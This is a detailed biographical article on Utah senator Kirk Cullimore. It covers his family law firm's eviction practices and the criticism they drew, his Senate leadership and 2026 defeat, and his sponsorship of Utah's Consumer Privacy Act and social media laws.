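# Kirk Cullimore: Utah lawyer, Senate majority leader and sponsor of privacy and AI laws

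## Legal career and the dispute over his landlord-tenant practice

Kirk A. Cullimore Jr. is a Republican lawyer from Sandy, Utah, who entered the state Senate in 2019 and became majority leader, the second-ranking post in the Senate's majority party, in January 2025. He lost his seat in November 2026, as KSL's *Cullimore concedes Utah Senate race to Democrat who wants new leadership* reported. He was chief sponsor of Utah's Consumer Privacy Act of 2022 and Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024. Until 2023 he also worked at his father's law firm, which files more evictions than any other in Utah, and critics objected to the overlap between the two jobs for much of his first term.

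### A part-time Legislature

Most of Utah's 104 legislators earn their living from other work. The legislature pays them $301 per legislative day, according to Ballotpedia's *Kirk Cullimore*. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project's *How Utah lawmakers disclose–or don’t disclose– conflicts of interest* reviewed the disclosure forms that members filed in 2024. It found that attorney was the most common occupation, with 16 members, and that 51% of senators had some involvement in real estate. Members must report their employers, businesses and larger sources of income. The state elections office checks that the forms are complete and on time, but Utah does not fully audit them.

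The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 462 Unlawful Detainer Amendments* (2020) is the official log of an eviction bill that later became central to the dispute over the Cullimore firm. "Unlawful detainer" means staying in a rental after the right to it has ended. Representative James Dunnigan introduced the bill on 3 March 2020, and a House committee approved his substitute text two days later. The House passed it 72–0 on 9 March, and the Senate passed it 28–0 on 12 March. The governor signed it on 30 March, and it took effect on 12 May.

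Cullimore's career has also repeatedly involved the Division of Consumer Protection, an office in Utah's Department of Commerce that administers the state's consumer laws. His 2024 AI law covered any business that the Division regulates, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). Apartment owners sometimes need lawyers to deal with the Division.

### From music to his father's firm

Cullimore was a musician before he became a lawyer. He earned an associate degree in music from Utah Valley University in 1997 and a bachelor's degree from Brigham Young University in 2000. He taught and played professionally for six years, started his own studio, and graduated from the University of Oklahoma College of Law in 2008, according to the Suzuki Association of the Americas' *Kirk Cullimore*. He stayed in Oklahoma at first and practised mainly federal Indian law, the US law on tribes and their relations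 with government. His work there included tribal business deals, gaming law and drafting tribal policies, according to PoliticIt Podcast.

Back in Utah he joined the Law Offices of Kirk A. Cullimore, the firm founded by his father, Kirk Cullimore Sr. On 28 January 2019, four weeks into his first term, he signed the Utah Senate's *Conflict of Interest & Financial Disclosure* (2019). The form lists his job as managing attorney for that year and the year before, and the firm as his only source of income of $5,000 or more. He left blank the space for businesses that he owned or in which he was an officer, and the firm's website names Cullimore Sr. as owner, though newspapers often called the younger Cullimore a partner.

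Some online sources say Cullimore set up a private practice in 2012. According to the form, he was not running one when he took office, but the form goes back only to 2018, so he may have had one and closed it before then.

Cullimore Sr. has practised since 1982 and is a past president of the Utah Apartment Association, the landlords' trade group, according to the Law Offices of Kirk A. Cullimore. The firm also advertises that it never represents tenants and that no other Utah firm files as many evictions. According to court filings, it brought 2,284 eviction suits in Salt Lake County alone in 2019. Peterson, Jones and colleagues reported in *Critics see law firm's debt collection maneuver as an abuse* that in 2020, when evictions fell across the state, the firm brought 2,053 eviction suits, 45% of Utah's total, and 2,731 debt-collection claims.

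### How an eviction debt grew

An eviction starts with a written notice, which usually gives the tenant three days to fix a breach such as unpaid rent. If the tenant does not, the landlord can sue, and the tenant has three days to file an answer. A tenant who files nothing will typically lose by default, according to the Law Offices of Kirk A. Cullimore's *Utah Eviction Process*. The court then returns the home to the landlord and enters a money judgment against the tenant.

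That judgment can be far larger than the missed rent. Under the Utah Legislature's *Unlawful Detainer Amendments* (2020), the enacted text of House Bill 462, a tenant who loses owes the rent, three times the damages the court assesses, and the landlord's costs and reasonable attorney fees. Peterson reported in February 2020, in *A Utah senator who has had run-ins with judge has a bill*, that more than a third of the firm's Salt Lake County cases in 2019 ended in default and that its standard fee request in such a case was $727.50.

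After the landlord regained the apartment and found further costs, such as cleaning or repairs, the firm could ask the court for an amended judgment, which adds to what the tenant already owes. It mailed notice of the motion to the tenant's last known address, which was sometimes the apartment the tenant had just lost. Most leases at the complexes the firm represented charged 24% annual interest on eviction debts.

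In January 2021 the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, a nonprofit newsroom, published its study of these motions in partnership with the state's largest newspaper, as The Salt Lake Tribune's *Lawmaker’s firm squeezes thousands from renters months after evictions*. The reporters reviewed more than 1,000 eviction cases, including 390 in which the firm had later sought to add damages. They also interviewed 102 of the tenants. More than a third of those said that they had received no notice of court dates at which they could have argued their side. That share rests on the memory of the people the reporters reached, so it is weaker evidence than the totals from the court files:

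| Year | Amended judgments won by the firm | Money added | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 124 | $406,247 | about $3,280 |
| 2020 | 202 | $751,206 | about $3,720 |

Nichole Anderson, a librarian in Ogden, was one of the tenants. She moved out of an apartment in 2019 and told the management, but her name stayed on the lease, so the eviction complaint named her too when her husband stopped paying rent. The first judgment against her was for $2,488. She was still struggling to pay it in the spring of 2020, when the firm filed to raise it to $5,367, citing damages discovered almost a year after the event. If her lease carried the usual 24% interest, the annual charge would have risen from about $600 to nearly $1,300. She learned of the hearing only afterward, because the notice had gone to an address where she had not lived for years. Dave Todd, an attorney at the firm, replied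 that it had mailed the notice to her last known address, as the law requires, and had also emailed her. Anderson disputes that the firm emailed her.

Other tenants' debts rose more steeply. One tenant owed $274 when evicted in February 2019. Two weeks later the judgment was $3,803, and roughly 16 months after that a new judgment was $9,290.

Cullimore defended the late motions by saying that landlords are sometimes slow to tell the firm about damage and "might sit on it a while". He added that finding a former tenant takes time and money, so it can make sense to wait until the firm has confirmed where the person lives. The reporters answered that a typical address search costs a dollar and takes minutes. George Sutton, a banking lawyer who defends tenants for free, objected that apartment managers could support their claims with general estimates instead of receipts. Cullimore said that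 the firm usually has documentation and that landlords must produce receipts if anyone asks for an evidentiary hearing. He thought such hearings happened "often enough". The 2020 cases, which numbered more than 200, included three requests for a hearing.

### The 180-day limit

The investigation's most serious allegation concerned House Bill 462. Dunnigan had told a House committee that landlords had unlimited time to seek extra damages and that his bill would limit them to 180 days. He later called the limit a concession to renters. Yet between 12 May 2020, when the law took effect, and 14 December, the firm filed and won 54 motions that missed the deadline. These motions came an average of a year after the eviction filing and added $238,751 to tenants' debts.

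Cullimore said he understood the law not to prohibit new damages after 180 days. The wording mostly contradicts him. A court may modify a judgment if a party submits the motion within 180 days of the tenant's leaving or of the enforcement of the eviction order, whichever comes first. The next line lets a court allow a later motion by granting additional time, and it sets no test for this because Dunnigan's substitute had dropped a requirement to show good cause. But according to the investigation, judges approved all 54 without requiring any special hearing or motion from the firm, and if they could do that, it is hard to see what purpose the deadline served.

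Nearly all of the 54 motions must have concerned people who had lost their homes before the law existed, since a tenant who left on the day it took effect would have passed the 180-day mark on 8 November. Cullimore does not raise this in his published replies. Whether the new limit covered those older evictions is a legal question that cannot be settled by counting motions. Dunnigan called the late filings concerning and said he would have expected the courts to know the rules had changed.

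The firm made the filings, and the investigation did not report how many Cullimore handled himself. He told Peterson and his co-authors that he had stepped back from eviction work in the middle of 2020, but he still defended the firm's methods, including one that few lawyers had heard of. When a person with an old eviction debt sued the firm or one of its landlord clients, the firm would sometimes seize the lawsuit as an asset, have it sold at auction, buy it and dismiss it. In 2013 a federal judge, Paul Warner, allowed this against a woman who had accused the firm of threatening her with arrest over a debt, but he called the practice "at best questionable, and at worst unconscionable". Cullimore said that even baseless suits cost clients money to fight, and he denied that the tactic was unethical, since a court had found it legal.

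### The apartment association and the landlord grants

Before his election, Cullimore was also general counsel of the Utah Apartment Association, which lobbies for landlords. He served as its government affairs chair for several years, including part of his time in the Senate. The association helped write House Bill 462.

Before he became a senator, Cullimore took part in talks that led to a state fund that later paid his firm's clients. A 2017 bill would have ended legal protection for tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, the federal rent subsidy for people on low incomes. Landlords and a homeless advocate agreed on a compromise that kept the protection, and the state set aside $500,000 for grants to landlords whose voucher tenants had left damage or unpaid rent. Landlords who won a judgment in small-claims court could then collect up to $5,000, and the process cleared the debt from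 the tenant's credit record.

From 2018 to July 2020, the firm received about $235,980 from the fund, more than any other recipient, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah senator, a top lawyer for landlords, draws heavily from a state*. Nearly $98,940 of that had come since March 2020, and a sizable share of the recent money covered the firm's own legal fees. When the fund ran out of money, Cullimore joined state officials and the association in urging a state housing board to replenish it. He told the board that his firm had $71,000 in claims ready to file and another $288,000 in judgments that still needed minor paperwork. The board added $500,000 to the fund.

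June Hiatt, an organizer with the nonprofit Utah Renters Together, accused Cullimore of "misusing his role" to benefit himself and his clients. He answered that he collected the grants for landlords, who could rarely recover such losses from very poor tenants, and that small landlords would be more reluctant to take vouchers without the money. The state official in charge of the program said people felt it had operated well. Cullimore said "Hell no" when asked whether he would press fellow legislators for yearly funding.

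The same article printed emails from the first weeks of the pandemic, when the courts had slowed down. On 17 March 2020 Cullimore called a court administrator with ideas for staggering hearings. Six days later he wrote to the presiding judge of the 3rd District about 66 default evictions that needed only a signature, arguing that the tenants had fallen behind before any lockdown. Cullimore Sr. made the same argument more bluntly on 31 March, adding that his clients felt the courts "are not doing their job".

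### His bills on courts and debts

The sharpest complaints about Cullimore's two roles came in 2020 over his resolution SJR5, which would have let any lawyer remove one judge from a civil case without giving a reason. The year before, Judge Laura Scott had challenged his firm in 60 cases and cut the attorney fees it received by more than half, reasoning that legal secretaries did most of the work by filling in the same forms each time. Cullimore said the resolution had nothing to do with Scott. He said he got the idea from other civil lawyers, including his brother in Arizona, that about 15 states had something similar, and that he meant it for complex lawsuits that some judges lack the background to handle. He also said a replacement judge might be just as hard on the firm. Peterson checked that claim against the 2019 records and found that most judges never challenged the firm's filings,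 so a different judge would probably have helped the firm, though this does not prove a motive. The resolution cleared a committee 4–1, with Cullimore voting yes, and died on 12 March 2020. The Legislature passed a similar measure in 2024 under other sponsors.

Judges had also objected in nine cases in 2019 to the firm's habit of mailing papers to apartments after it had evicted the tenants. Cullimore called this standard practice and said that defendants had to keep the court informed. House Bill 462 wrote much the same rule into law. A tenant must provide a current address within 30 days of the eviction order, and if the tenant does not, neither the landlord nor the court has to search for it. The 5 March substitute text of the bill, the Utah Legislature's *Unlawful Detainer Amendments* (2020), lists Cullimore as Senate sponsor, but the enacted version lists David Hinkins.

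Cullimore's own bill, SB220, dealt with confessions of judgment, agreements in which a debtor gives up in advance the right to contest a claim in court. A 2019 law had voided those signed before any default. SB220 allowed early signing again, except in employment and certain consumer credit contracts. Sutton predicted that landlords would start putting such clauses in leases. Cullimore said he had commercial loans in mind and believed courts would not accept the clauses in leases (Gehrke, *Could tenants suffer and a senator’s business benefit from multiple bills*, 2020). The governor signed the bill on 31 March 2020 (LegiScan, *Confession of Judgment Amendments*, 2020).

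Gehrke, a columnist openly critical of the senator, cited other cases. SB177, which failed, would have moved debt-collection suits like the firm's into justice courts. Cullimore also amended a bill against jailing debtors to stop lenders, but not other creditors such as landlords, from obtaining arrest warrants. He said some collection firms "like to have this tool in their back pocket" and did not abuse it. He told Gehrke, "I can appreciate the appearance of this," referring to the whole pattern. He added that in a citizen legislature, people bring bills about courts and collections to the member who knows the subject.

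Cullimore returned to the issue of evictions in 2026, when he was no longer an eviction lawyer. His SB270 originally proposed a separate Collections and Housing Court, a plan the Utah State Bar supported, according to KSL's *Utah bill would establish new court to hear eviction cases*. In the video report of the same title, he credited the idea to the Utah Bar Foundation and argued that a single court would let advocacy groups based in Salt Lake City help more people across the state. The version that passed, the Utah Legislature's *State Court Amendments* (2026), only allows the Judicial Council to set up a division within the existing district court.

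### Leaving the firm

Cullimore left the firm in 2023, and both he and his father attributed this to the time his legislative work took. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Sen. Kirk Cullimore, long criticized for his role in landlord issues*, Cullimore said that his father contacted him at the end of that year's session and wanted him to give more attention to the firm and less to the Legislature. Cullimore Sr. called him "a great and effective attorney" whose leadership duties had created extra work for everyone else in the office. Cullimore said other firms would have hired him, but "they weren't going to tolerate me being in the ...". He acknowledged that he had "taken a lot of arrows" at the Capitol over the firm, though neither man gave that as the reason he left.

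He opened his own practice, KCJR Legal, and said that he no longer took eviction or collection cases. He still did contract work on fair housing for his father's firm, and he represented apartment owners in compliance actions with the Division of Consumer Protection and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. He also structured business deals, handled some real estate development and worked with an artificial intelligence startup.

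The newspaper did not name the startup or say whether Cullimore was its lawyer, adviser or an owner. A disclosure form might not reveal it either, because Utah requires a lawyer to list his practice but not his clients, although he would have to list a company he owned or served as an officer. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project reviewed the 2024 forms and identified 13 legislators who had left businesses off, and Cullimore was not among them. His official Utah Senate biography lists technology issues as one of his firm's specialities and mentions no startup. In June 2023, he and Representative Jefferson Moss assembled the task force that preceded the AI Policy Act, according to TechBuzz News (2024). The newspaper reported no connection between that work and the startup.

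## Elections, Senate leadership and the 2026 defeat

Cullimore easily won election to the Utah Senate in 2018 and 2022 and rose to majority leader. He lost his seat in 2026 while competing to become Senate president.

### The elections of 2018 and 2022

Cullimore's first race was in District 9, where Senate president Wayne Niederhauser was retiring. No Democrat was on the November ballot. His only listed opponent was Alexander Castagno of the United Utah Party, a small centrist party, and Cullimore won almost two-thirds of the vote.

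Utah redrew its legislative districts after the 2020 census, so in 2022 he ran in a new District 19, which covers parts of Salt Lake County and Utah County. Beverly Astin challenged him for the Republican nomination. He beat her by 134 votes to 31 at the party convention in April, and the party cancelled its primary. His campaign took in about $293,000, according to Ballotpedia, which also gives the votes for his first two elections:

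| Year | District | Cullimore | Democrat | United Utah Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9 | 24,410 (65.2%) | none | Alexander Castagno, 12,639 (33.8%) |
| 2022 | 19 | 28,020 (58.4%) | Parker Bond, 16,626 (34.7%) | Tyler Peterson, 3,301 (6.9%) |
| 2026 | 19 | 21,113 (45.9%) | Shana Anderson, 24,859 (54.1%) | none |

The 2022 election came 22 months after the newspaper investigation of his firm's evictions. Cullimore's share of the vote was lower than in 2018, but he was running in a different district and this time faced a Democrat, so the drop is poor evidence that the criticism lost him votes.

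District 19 was less safe for Cullimore in Salt Lake County than in Utah County. In the Salt Lake County part, which cast about nine in ten of the votes, he won 56.2% in 2022, according to Salt Lake County's *General election results* (2022). Subtracting those votes from the district total gives him about 77% in the Utah County part.

### Committees and early bills

Cullimore chaired the budget subcommittee for infrastructure and general government in 2019 and 2020, according to his Suzuki Association of the Americas profile. The subcommittee works on spending for areas such as roads, state buildings and administrative agencies.

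FastDemocracy's *Kirk A. Cullimore* lists more than a dozen other committee seats. Business and Labor was closest in subject to his later privacy and AI laws, because it handles bills on commerce, employment and professional licensing. He also sat on Judiciary, Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice; Revenue and Taxation; Rules, which sends each new bill to a committee; and Executive Appropriations, which puts together the state budget. Several other seats were on confirmation committees, which examine the governor's nominees for state posts and judgeships.

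Cullimore's 2021 bill SB2004 let workers refuse an employer's vaccine requirement for medical or religious reasons, or because of a "sincerely held personal belief". He had argued that a business that mandates a medical procedure should "take on some form of liability" for it. Governor Spencer Cox signed the bill that November. Another of his 2021 bills, which did not pass, would have made local governments liable for injuries and damage in a riot if they had told police to hold back, unless they did so for the officers' safety.

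### From assistant whip to majority leader

Republican senators choose their leaders in closed meetings after each general election. They first elected Cullimore majority assistant whip in 2020. Whips count votes and keep party members informed, and the assistant whip is the most junior of the four main leaders. The post opened when Dan Hemmert, the majority whip, left to run the governor's economic development office and Ann Millner, the assistant whip, replaced him, according to Davis Journal's *Millner takes role of majority whip in the Senate* (2021). The whole team kept its posts in November 2022, as KUER's *There's one new face in Utah's GOP legislative leadership for 2023* (2022) reported.

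Two years later Cullimore ran against the majority leader, Evan Vickers, a pharmacist from Cedar City who had held the post since 2019. Deseret News' *Utah legislative leadership teams for 2025* (2024) reported the contest, and the Utah Senate (2024) announced Cullimore's win on 7 November 2024. He moved from assistant whip to leader, skipping a rank. Millner lost her post as whip to Chris Wilson, so only Cullimore and the Senate president, Stuart Adams, remained from the old leadership team. Cullimore began work as leader on 21 January 2025.

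Some news reports got details of this wrong. KSL's *Top Utah lawmakers announce leadership changes following election results* called Cullimore the former majority whip, but the official 2023–24 list, which Utah Policy reprinted in *President Adams announces 2023/24 committee assignments and extended leadership team*, names Millner as majority whip and Cullimore as assistant whip. Gehrke (2026), in *Blue wave propels southern Utah leader to Senate's most powerful role*, dated Vickers's loss to 2025, the year Cullimore took over.

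The vote took place behind closed doors, so it is unclear why his colleagues preferred him. He told reporters that "this wasn't about different policy, direction or anything like that", according to FOX 13 News' *Utah Senate Republicans shake up leadership* (2024). The new leaders presented the change as a chance for other people to serve, and Cullimore called the contest "cordial and classy". He named energy, the economy and housing as priorities for his first session as leader, and wanted the state to encourage more building, especially of affordable first homes.

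### What a majority leader can do to a bill

The majority leader manages the Senate's daily floor business and can ask the chamber to take a bill up early or set it aside. Utah's regular session lasts 45 days, and a bill fails if it has not passed both chambers by the last night, so a delay can defeat a bill even if nobody has voted against it. The leader also helps set the party's priorities, and his seat on Executive Appropriations gives him a say in whether bills that cost money are funded.

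His formal powers are limited, though. He has one vote of 29, and the Senate president appoints the committees. To pass a bill, he has to persuade at least 14 other senators, as well as the House and usually the governor. Much of his influence comes from private party meetings, where Republicans can settle their differences before a public vote. With 22 of the 29 seats before the 2026 election, they could pass almost anything they agreed on.

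### Three disputed measures

Three measures from his years in leadership drew wide opposition. Each would have taken a decision away from voters, cities or other local bodies.

The first was Amendment D, a proposed amendment to the state constitution. In 2018, Utah voters had approved a ballot initiative against partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favor one party. The Legislature later replaced it with a weaker law, and in July 2024 the Utah Supreme Court ruled that lawmakers could not freely undo an initiative that reforms the government. Republicans responded in August with an amendment that would have confirmed their power to change or repeal any initiative, and Cullimore, then assistant whip, helped push it through the Legislature. Supporters feared that wealthy groups from outside Utah would use initiatives to pass laws that elected lawmakers could never correct. Opponents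 said the amendment would let politicians cancel the initiatives meant to restrain them, leaving those initiatives with little value.

The amendment still needed voters' approval. Courts ruled that its description on the ballot was misleading, and the state did not count the votes cast on it in November 2024. House Speaker Mike Schultz acknowledged to FOX 13 News that he had made mistakes with the wording but insisted it was factual.

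In 2025 Cullimore was the Senate floor sponsor of a bill that made Utah the first state to ban adding fluoride, a mineral that reduces tooth decay, to public drinking water. Cities could no longer decide the question locally. Supporters said people should choose for themselves whether to take fluoride, and some doubted it was safe. Dentists warned that poor children would have more cavities, because fluoridated water protects even those who never see a dentist.

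The same year he sponsored House Bill 267 in the Senate. It barred collective bargaining for public employees such as teachers, firefighters and police officers, meaning that a union could not negotiate pay and conditions for a whole workforce. Supporters said unions should not negotiate for workers who had not joined them, and that public bodies should answer to taxpayers. The unions said their members would lose their main way of influencing pay and safety at work. They collected enough signatures to force a public vote on the law, and the Legislature repealed it in December 2025, before the vote.

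The fluoride ban is the only one of the three measures that took effect and lasted. Cullimore's party had the votes to pass the other two in the Legislature, but each then faced a court challenge or a petition drive.

### The opening for Senate president

Adams, Senate president since 2019, lost the Republican primary in his district on 23 June 2026. Stephanie Hollist won 43% of the vote, Adams 34% and a third candidate 23%. He conceded that night (Comer 2026, *Election results*). Gehrke attributed the upset to Adams's role in approving a controversial data center in Box Elder County.

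The result sent "shockwaves" through the Legislature, according to News From The States' *Unpacking Utah's primary upsets*. Senate Republicans would not choose a new president until after the general election, but Vickers entered the race almost at once. Cullimore also ran, and KSL described him as the frontrunner. No other senator filed, so the two men competed again, as they had in 2024, this time for a higher post.

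Cullimore had no Republican challenger in 2026. Shana Anderson, an Army veteran, won the Democratic nomination over Salvador Giove. Donald Trump had carried District 19 by 8.9 points in the 2024 presidential election, his smallest margin in the ten Republican-held Senate seats on the 2026 ballot, but a Republican leader could still normally expect to hold it.

### Defeat and succession

On election night, 3 November, more than a dozen Republican legislators, including Cullimore, trailed their Democratic challengers, according to KSL's *Top Utah Senate leader, other lawmakers trail challengers on big night*. He conceded on 6 November, the day Senate Republicans were due to choose new leaders.

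Vickers was now the only candidate for president. By that morning, Gehrke was reporting that Vickers would succeed Adams and become the first Senate president from southern Utah in seven decades. Don Ipson, a senator from the neighboring district, praised Vickers for giving the Democratic minority a voice. Winslow (2026) reported in *After the 'blue wave,' new leadership is chosen on Utah's Capitol Hill* that the Republicans settled on their new team that evening.

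The State Board of Canvassers certified the election on 23 November, according to KSL's *Utah board votes unanimously to certify the midterm election results*. Anderson won by 3,746 votes, a margin of about eight points. She received 8,233 more votes than Bond had in 2022, while Cullimore received 6,907 fewer than he had that year. The United Utah Party, which won 3,301 votes in 2022, had no candidate in 2026. Even if all of those voters had switched to Anderson, they would account for only about 40% of her gain over Bond.

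His support fell throughout the district. He still won 64.8% of the vote in the Utah County part, according to the Daily Herald's *Utah County election results canvassed; voter turnout lower than 2022 midterms* (2026), but that was about 12 points less than in 2022. If Utah County cast the same share of the district's votes as before, he took roughly 44% in the Salt Lake County part, also a drop of about 12 points.

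Cullimore mostly blamed the national mood, though he accepted that the Legislature bore some responsibility. Anderson put more weight on local causes and called for new leadership in both parties, KSL reported.

The results elsewhere in Utah support much of what Cullimore said. In all ten Republican-held Senate seats on the ballot, the party's candidate did worse than Trump had in 2024. The typical drop in the margin was about 14 points, which would have been enough to defeat Cullimore. His own margin fell 17 points, more than most, but Republicans in two other districts had larger drops. The comparison is rough, because different people vote in presidential and midterm elections and one of the ten Republicans faced a candidate from the small Forward Party instead of a Democrat. Still, a swing this broad is hard to explain by anything one senator did.

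There are also signs of the discontent with incumbents that Anderson described. Republican primary voters had rejected two sitting senators, Adams and Daniel McCay, in June. The extra three points that Cullimore lost may reflect his prominence as a leader or the union and fluoride fights, but could just as well reflect the makeup of his district. No Democratic incumbents in the Senate lost.

Cullimore was the only sitting Republican senator to lose in November. His party kept 21 of the 29 Senate seats but lost 16 House seats, and with them the two-thirds House majority that had let it override a governor's veto. Cullimore's term ends on 1 January 2027, when Anderson takes the seat.

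## The Utah Consumer Privacy Act and later privacy laws

Cullimore was still assistant whip when the Legislature passed his Utah Consumer Privacy Act in 2022. The act gives residents some control over the data that larger companies hold about them. He later had a part in the state's social media laws and sponsored two laws on digital identity.

### How Senate Bill 227 passed

By then Cullimore had sponsored the proposal for about two and a half years, according to IAPP (2022), the trade association for privacy professionals. An earlier version failed in the Senate in 2021, and he spent the following months collecting comments from businesses and consumer advocates.

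The 2022 attempt moved fast. According to the Utah Legislature's official log, *S.B. 227 Consumer Privacy Act* (2022), the bill became public on 17 February, 15 days before the session ended. A Senate committee replaced the text on 23 February. Two days later, the full Senate replaced it again and passed the bill 28–0. The House passed it 71–0 on 2 March, and Governor Cox signed it on 24 March. The law took effect on 31 December 2023, which gave companies 21 months to prepare.

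Cullimore told a House committee on 1 March that the bill "significantly pares back the more burdensome and confusing provisions" of other states' privacy laws. He warned members not to amend it, saying that he had "a very delicate and fragile coalition" and that almost any change would lose a lot of support. The committee adopted one amendment that day, but the coalition held together. He called the bill a good starting point and expected to adjust it in later years.

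### Who has to comply

The enrolled text of the Utah Legislature's *Consumer Privacy Act* (2022) applies to companies with annual revenue of at least $25 million that do business in Utah or aim products at its residents. It covers them only if they also handle the personal data of at least 100,000 Utah consumers in a calendar year, or handle the data of at least 25,000 and earn more than half of their gross revenue from selling personal data.

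The act would not apply to a retailer with $30 million in revenue, 90,000 Utah customers and no data sales. The retailer meets the revenue test, but it has fewer than the 100,000 customers required by one threshold and none of the data-sale revenue required by the other. If it had 120,000 customers, the act would apply and the retailer would have to honor the rights of all of them. A competitor with $20 million in revenue would fail the revenue test and stay outside the act even if it held data on a million Utahns.

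The act exempts government bodies, tribes, colleges, nonprofits, airlines, and the banks and health care organizations that federal privacy laws already regulate. It also exempts data that companies hold about people as employees or job applicants.

### What a consumer can do

A customer of the larger retailer can ask whether it holds data about her and see that data. She can get a portable copy of the data she supplied, or have it deleted. The retailer has 45 days to respond and can extend that once by another 45 days. She can also opt out of the sale of her data and of targeted advertising, which means ads chosen based on her activity on other companies' websites and apps.

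The right to delete covers only data the customer provided. The retailer would have to erase the address she typed at checkout, but it could keep an estimate of her income it bought from a data broker. The act also defines "sale" narrowly, as an exchange for money, so a company that swaps data for some other benefit is not selling it.

If the retailer ignores her, she cannot sue, because the act rules out a private right of action. She can complain to the Division of Consumer Protection, which may investigate. If the division's director has good reason to think there is substantial evidence of a violation, the director must refer the case to the attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and may decline to. Before bringing a case, the attorney general must send the retailer a written notice and wait 30 days. If the retailer fixes the problem in that time and promises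 in writing not to repeat it, the state cannot bring a case. Otherwise the state can recover the customer's actual damages and up to $7,500 per violation.

David Sonnenreich, a deputy attorney general, described these layers to IAPP as safeguards for businesses. He thought a lawsuit would happen only if a company disputed the findings of two agencies or was "being obstinate in some way".

### What the bill lost on the way

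The version that Cullimore introduced, also titled the Utah Legislature's *Consumer Privacy Act* (2022), was stronger in several respects:

| Provision | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting inaccurate data | Consumers had a right to it | No such right |
| Sensitive data, such as health, religion or precise location | Company needed consent first | Company must give notice and a chance to opt out |
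| Learning what a company holds | Categories of data | The data itself |
| How to make a request | Secure means, including an email address | Whatever means the company chooses |
| Charging more to people who opt out of targeted ads | Generally banned | Allowed |
| Maximum penalty, besides damages | $1,000 per affected consumer | $7,500 per violation |

Companies also gained more freedom to use personal data for internal research. The first version had limited them to data they could not readily tie to a particular person.

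Most of these changes favored business, but the broader right of access favored consumers, and the new penalty could favor either, because the act does not define how to count violations. Suppose the retailer's privacy notice broke the law and affected all 120,000 of its Utah customers. The introduced bill would have allowed a penalty of up to $120 million. Under the enacted text, the maximum is $7,500 if a court treats the notice as one violation, but $900 million if it counts each customer separately.

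The introduced bill already contained the 30-day cure period, the ban on private suits and the size thresholds, so if Cullimore conceded them in negotiations, he did so before February 2022. The two texts don't show who asked for each change, though state officials later attributed the lack of a right to correct personal data to concerns about the burden on business.

### Too weak, or one law too many

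Consumer advocates thought the bill conceded too much. Maureen Mahoney of Consumer Reports told IAPP that it lacked a global opt-out, which would let people refuse data sales by all companies at once. She doubted that the bill would change what Google and Facebook do, saw no chance of meaningful enforcement, and wanted the governor to send it back.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also found that the Utah act had "significantly fewer privacy protections than leading state frameworks". Its statement, *Utah Consumer Privacy Act Passes State Legislature*, counted Utah as the fourth state with a general privacy law, after California, Virginia and Colorado. Unlike Virginia's and Colorado's laws, the Utah act did not require consent for sensitive data. It did not make companies assess the risks of their data processing, and people could not opt out of profiling that leads to significant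 decisions about them.

The Libertas Institute, a free-market group in Utah, objected from the other side. Its paper *SB 227* argued that every additional state law raises compliance costs, mainly because each state's enforcers can interpret similar wording differently. The institute wanted a single federal law and thought Utah should meanwhile focus on data held by its own agencies.

Cullimore answered that the bill guaranteed consumers' rights without the red tape and gave businesses a standard they could work with. One of his critics, the Future of Privacy Forum, partly supported him on cost, since it expected few new difficulties for companies already preparing for the Virginia and Colorado laws. But this does not address the institute's point about conflicting interpretations. The 2021 defeat supports his claim that a stronger bill would have failed, but nobody voted against the 2022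 bill in either chamber, so he may have had votes to spare.

### One lawsuit in 18 months

The act required the attorney general and the Division to assess how well it was working. The Utah Attorney General and Utah Division of Consumer Protection (2025) submitted *A Report Evaluating the Utah Consumer Privacy Act* on 1 July 2025. In the first 18 months the Division received 32 complaints and referred one to the attorney general, who sent a notice in May 2025 and then sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

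Utah received fewer than two complaints a month. Connecticut received about five a month in the first half-year of its own privacy law, and Oregon about 18. The two agencies suggested that Utah receives few complaints because its population is fairly small and its residents are less inclined to complain to the government. Connecticut has about as many people as Utah, so population cannot explain the gap between those two states.

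Their other explanations are more convincing. Few people knew about the act, because the Legislature had set aside no money to publicize it. Fines from early cases were supposed to pay for education and later enforcement, but there had been none, so the account was still empty. Connecticut had set aside $250,000 to prepare for enforcement.

Despite the lack of complaints, the agencies wrote that many privacy policies appeared to violate the act on their face. Other states mostly find such cases by reading the policies themselves. In their first six months, Connecticut sent 10 warning letters this way and Oregon sent 21. In Utah, an attorney general who spots a violation has to refer it to the Division, wait for the Division to investigate and refer it back, and then give the company 30 days to fix it. Mahoney's prediction about enforcement has held up well so far.

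The agencies asked for power to investigate without a complaint and for a faster process when another state had already warned the same company. They also recommended a right to delete all personal data, consent for sensitive data, human review of harmful automated decisions and a universal opt-out. By then 19 states had privacy laws, and only Utah limited deletion to data the consumer had supplied.

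House Bill 418 of 2025 restored the right to correct data, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Utah Consumer Privacy Act*. The right takes effect on 1 July 2026, more than four years after Cullimore's bill lost it. From January 2027 the act will also cover data that vehicles collect, whatever the size of the company. The Utah Office of Data Privacy's *Legislative Update* (2026) lists Representative Kristen Chevrier and Senator Wayne Harper as the sponsors of that change.

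Lawmakers had still not adopted most of the other recommendations by August 2026, when the Utah Division of Consumer Protection presented several to them again. Its slides, *Utah Consumer Data Privacy Act* (2026), noted that companies still did not have to limit how much personal data they collect or what they use it for.

Cullimore later turned to the government's own data, as the Libertas Institute had wanted. In 2026 he was the Senate sponsor of House Bill 450, which revised the privacy rules for public bodies. He also sponsored a law requiring a statewide privacy agreement for school software.

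### His part in the social media laws

Cullimore was not the chief sponsor of either of Utah's two 2023 social media laws, though press accounts sometimes say he helped craft them. One of them, Senate Bill 152, required companies to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent for minors' accounts, according to Hunton's *Utah Legislature Passes Bills Restricting Social Media Accounts for Minors* (2023). BillSponsor's *Utah Senate Bill 152* (2023) lists Senator Michael McKell as its primary sponsor.

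The other was House Bill 311. The enrolled bill, the Utah Legislature's *Social Media Usage Amendments* (2023), lists Representative Jordan Teuscher as chief sponsor and Cullimore as Senate sponsor. The bill barred large platforms from using features that they knew, or should have known, would addict minors. The penalty was $250,000 per feature plus up to $2,500 for each Utah minor exposed to it. A platform could avoid the penalties by auditing its features every quarter and correcting any problem within 30 days.

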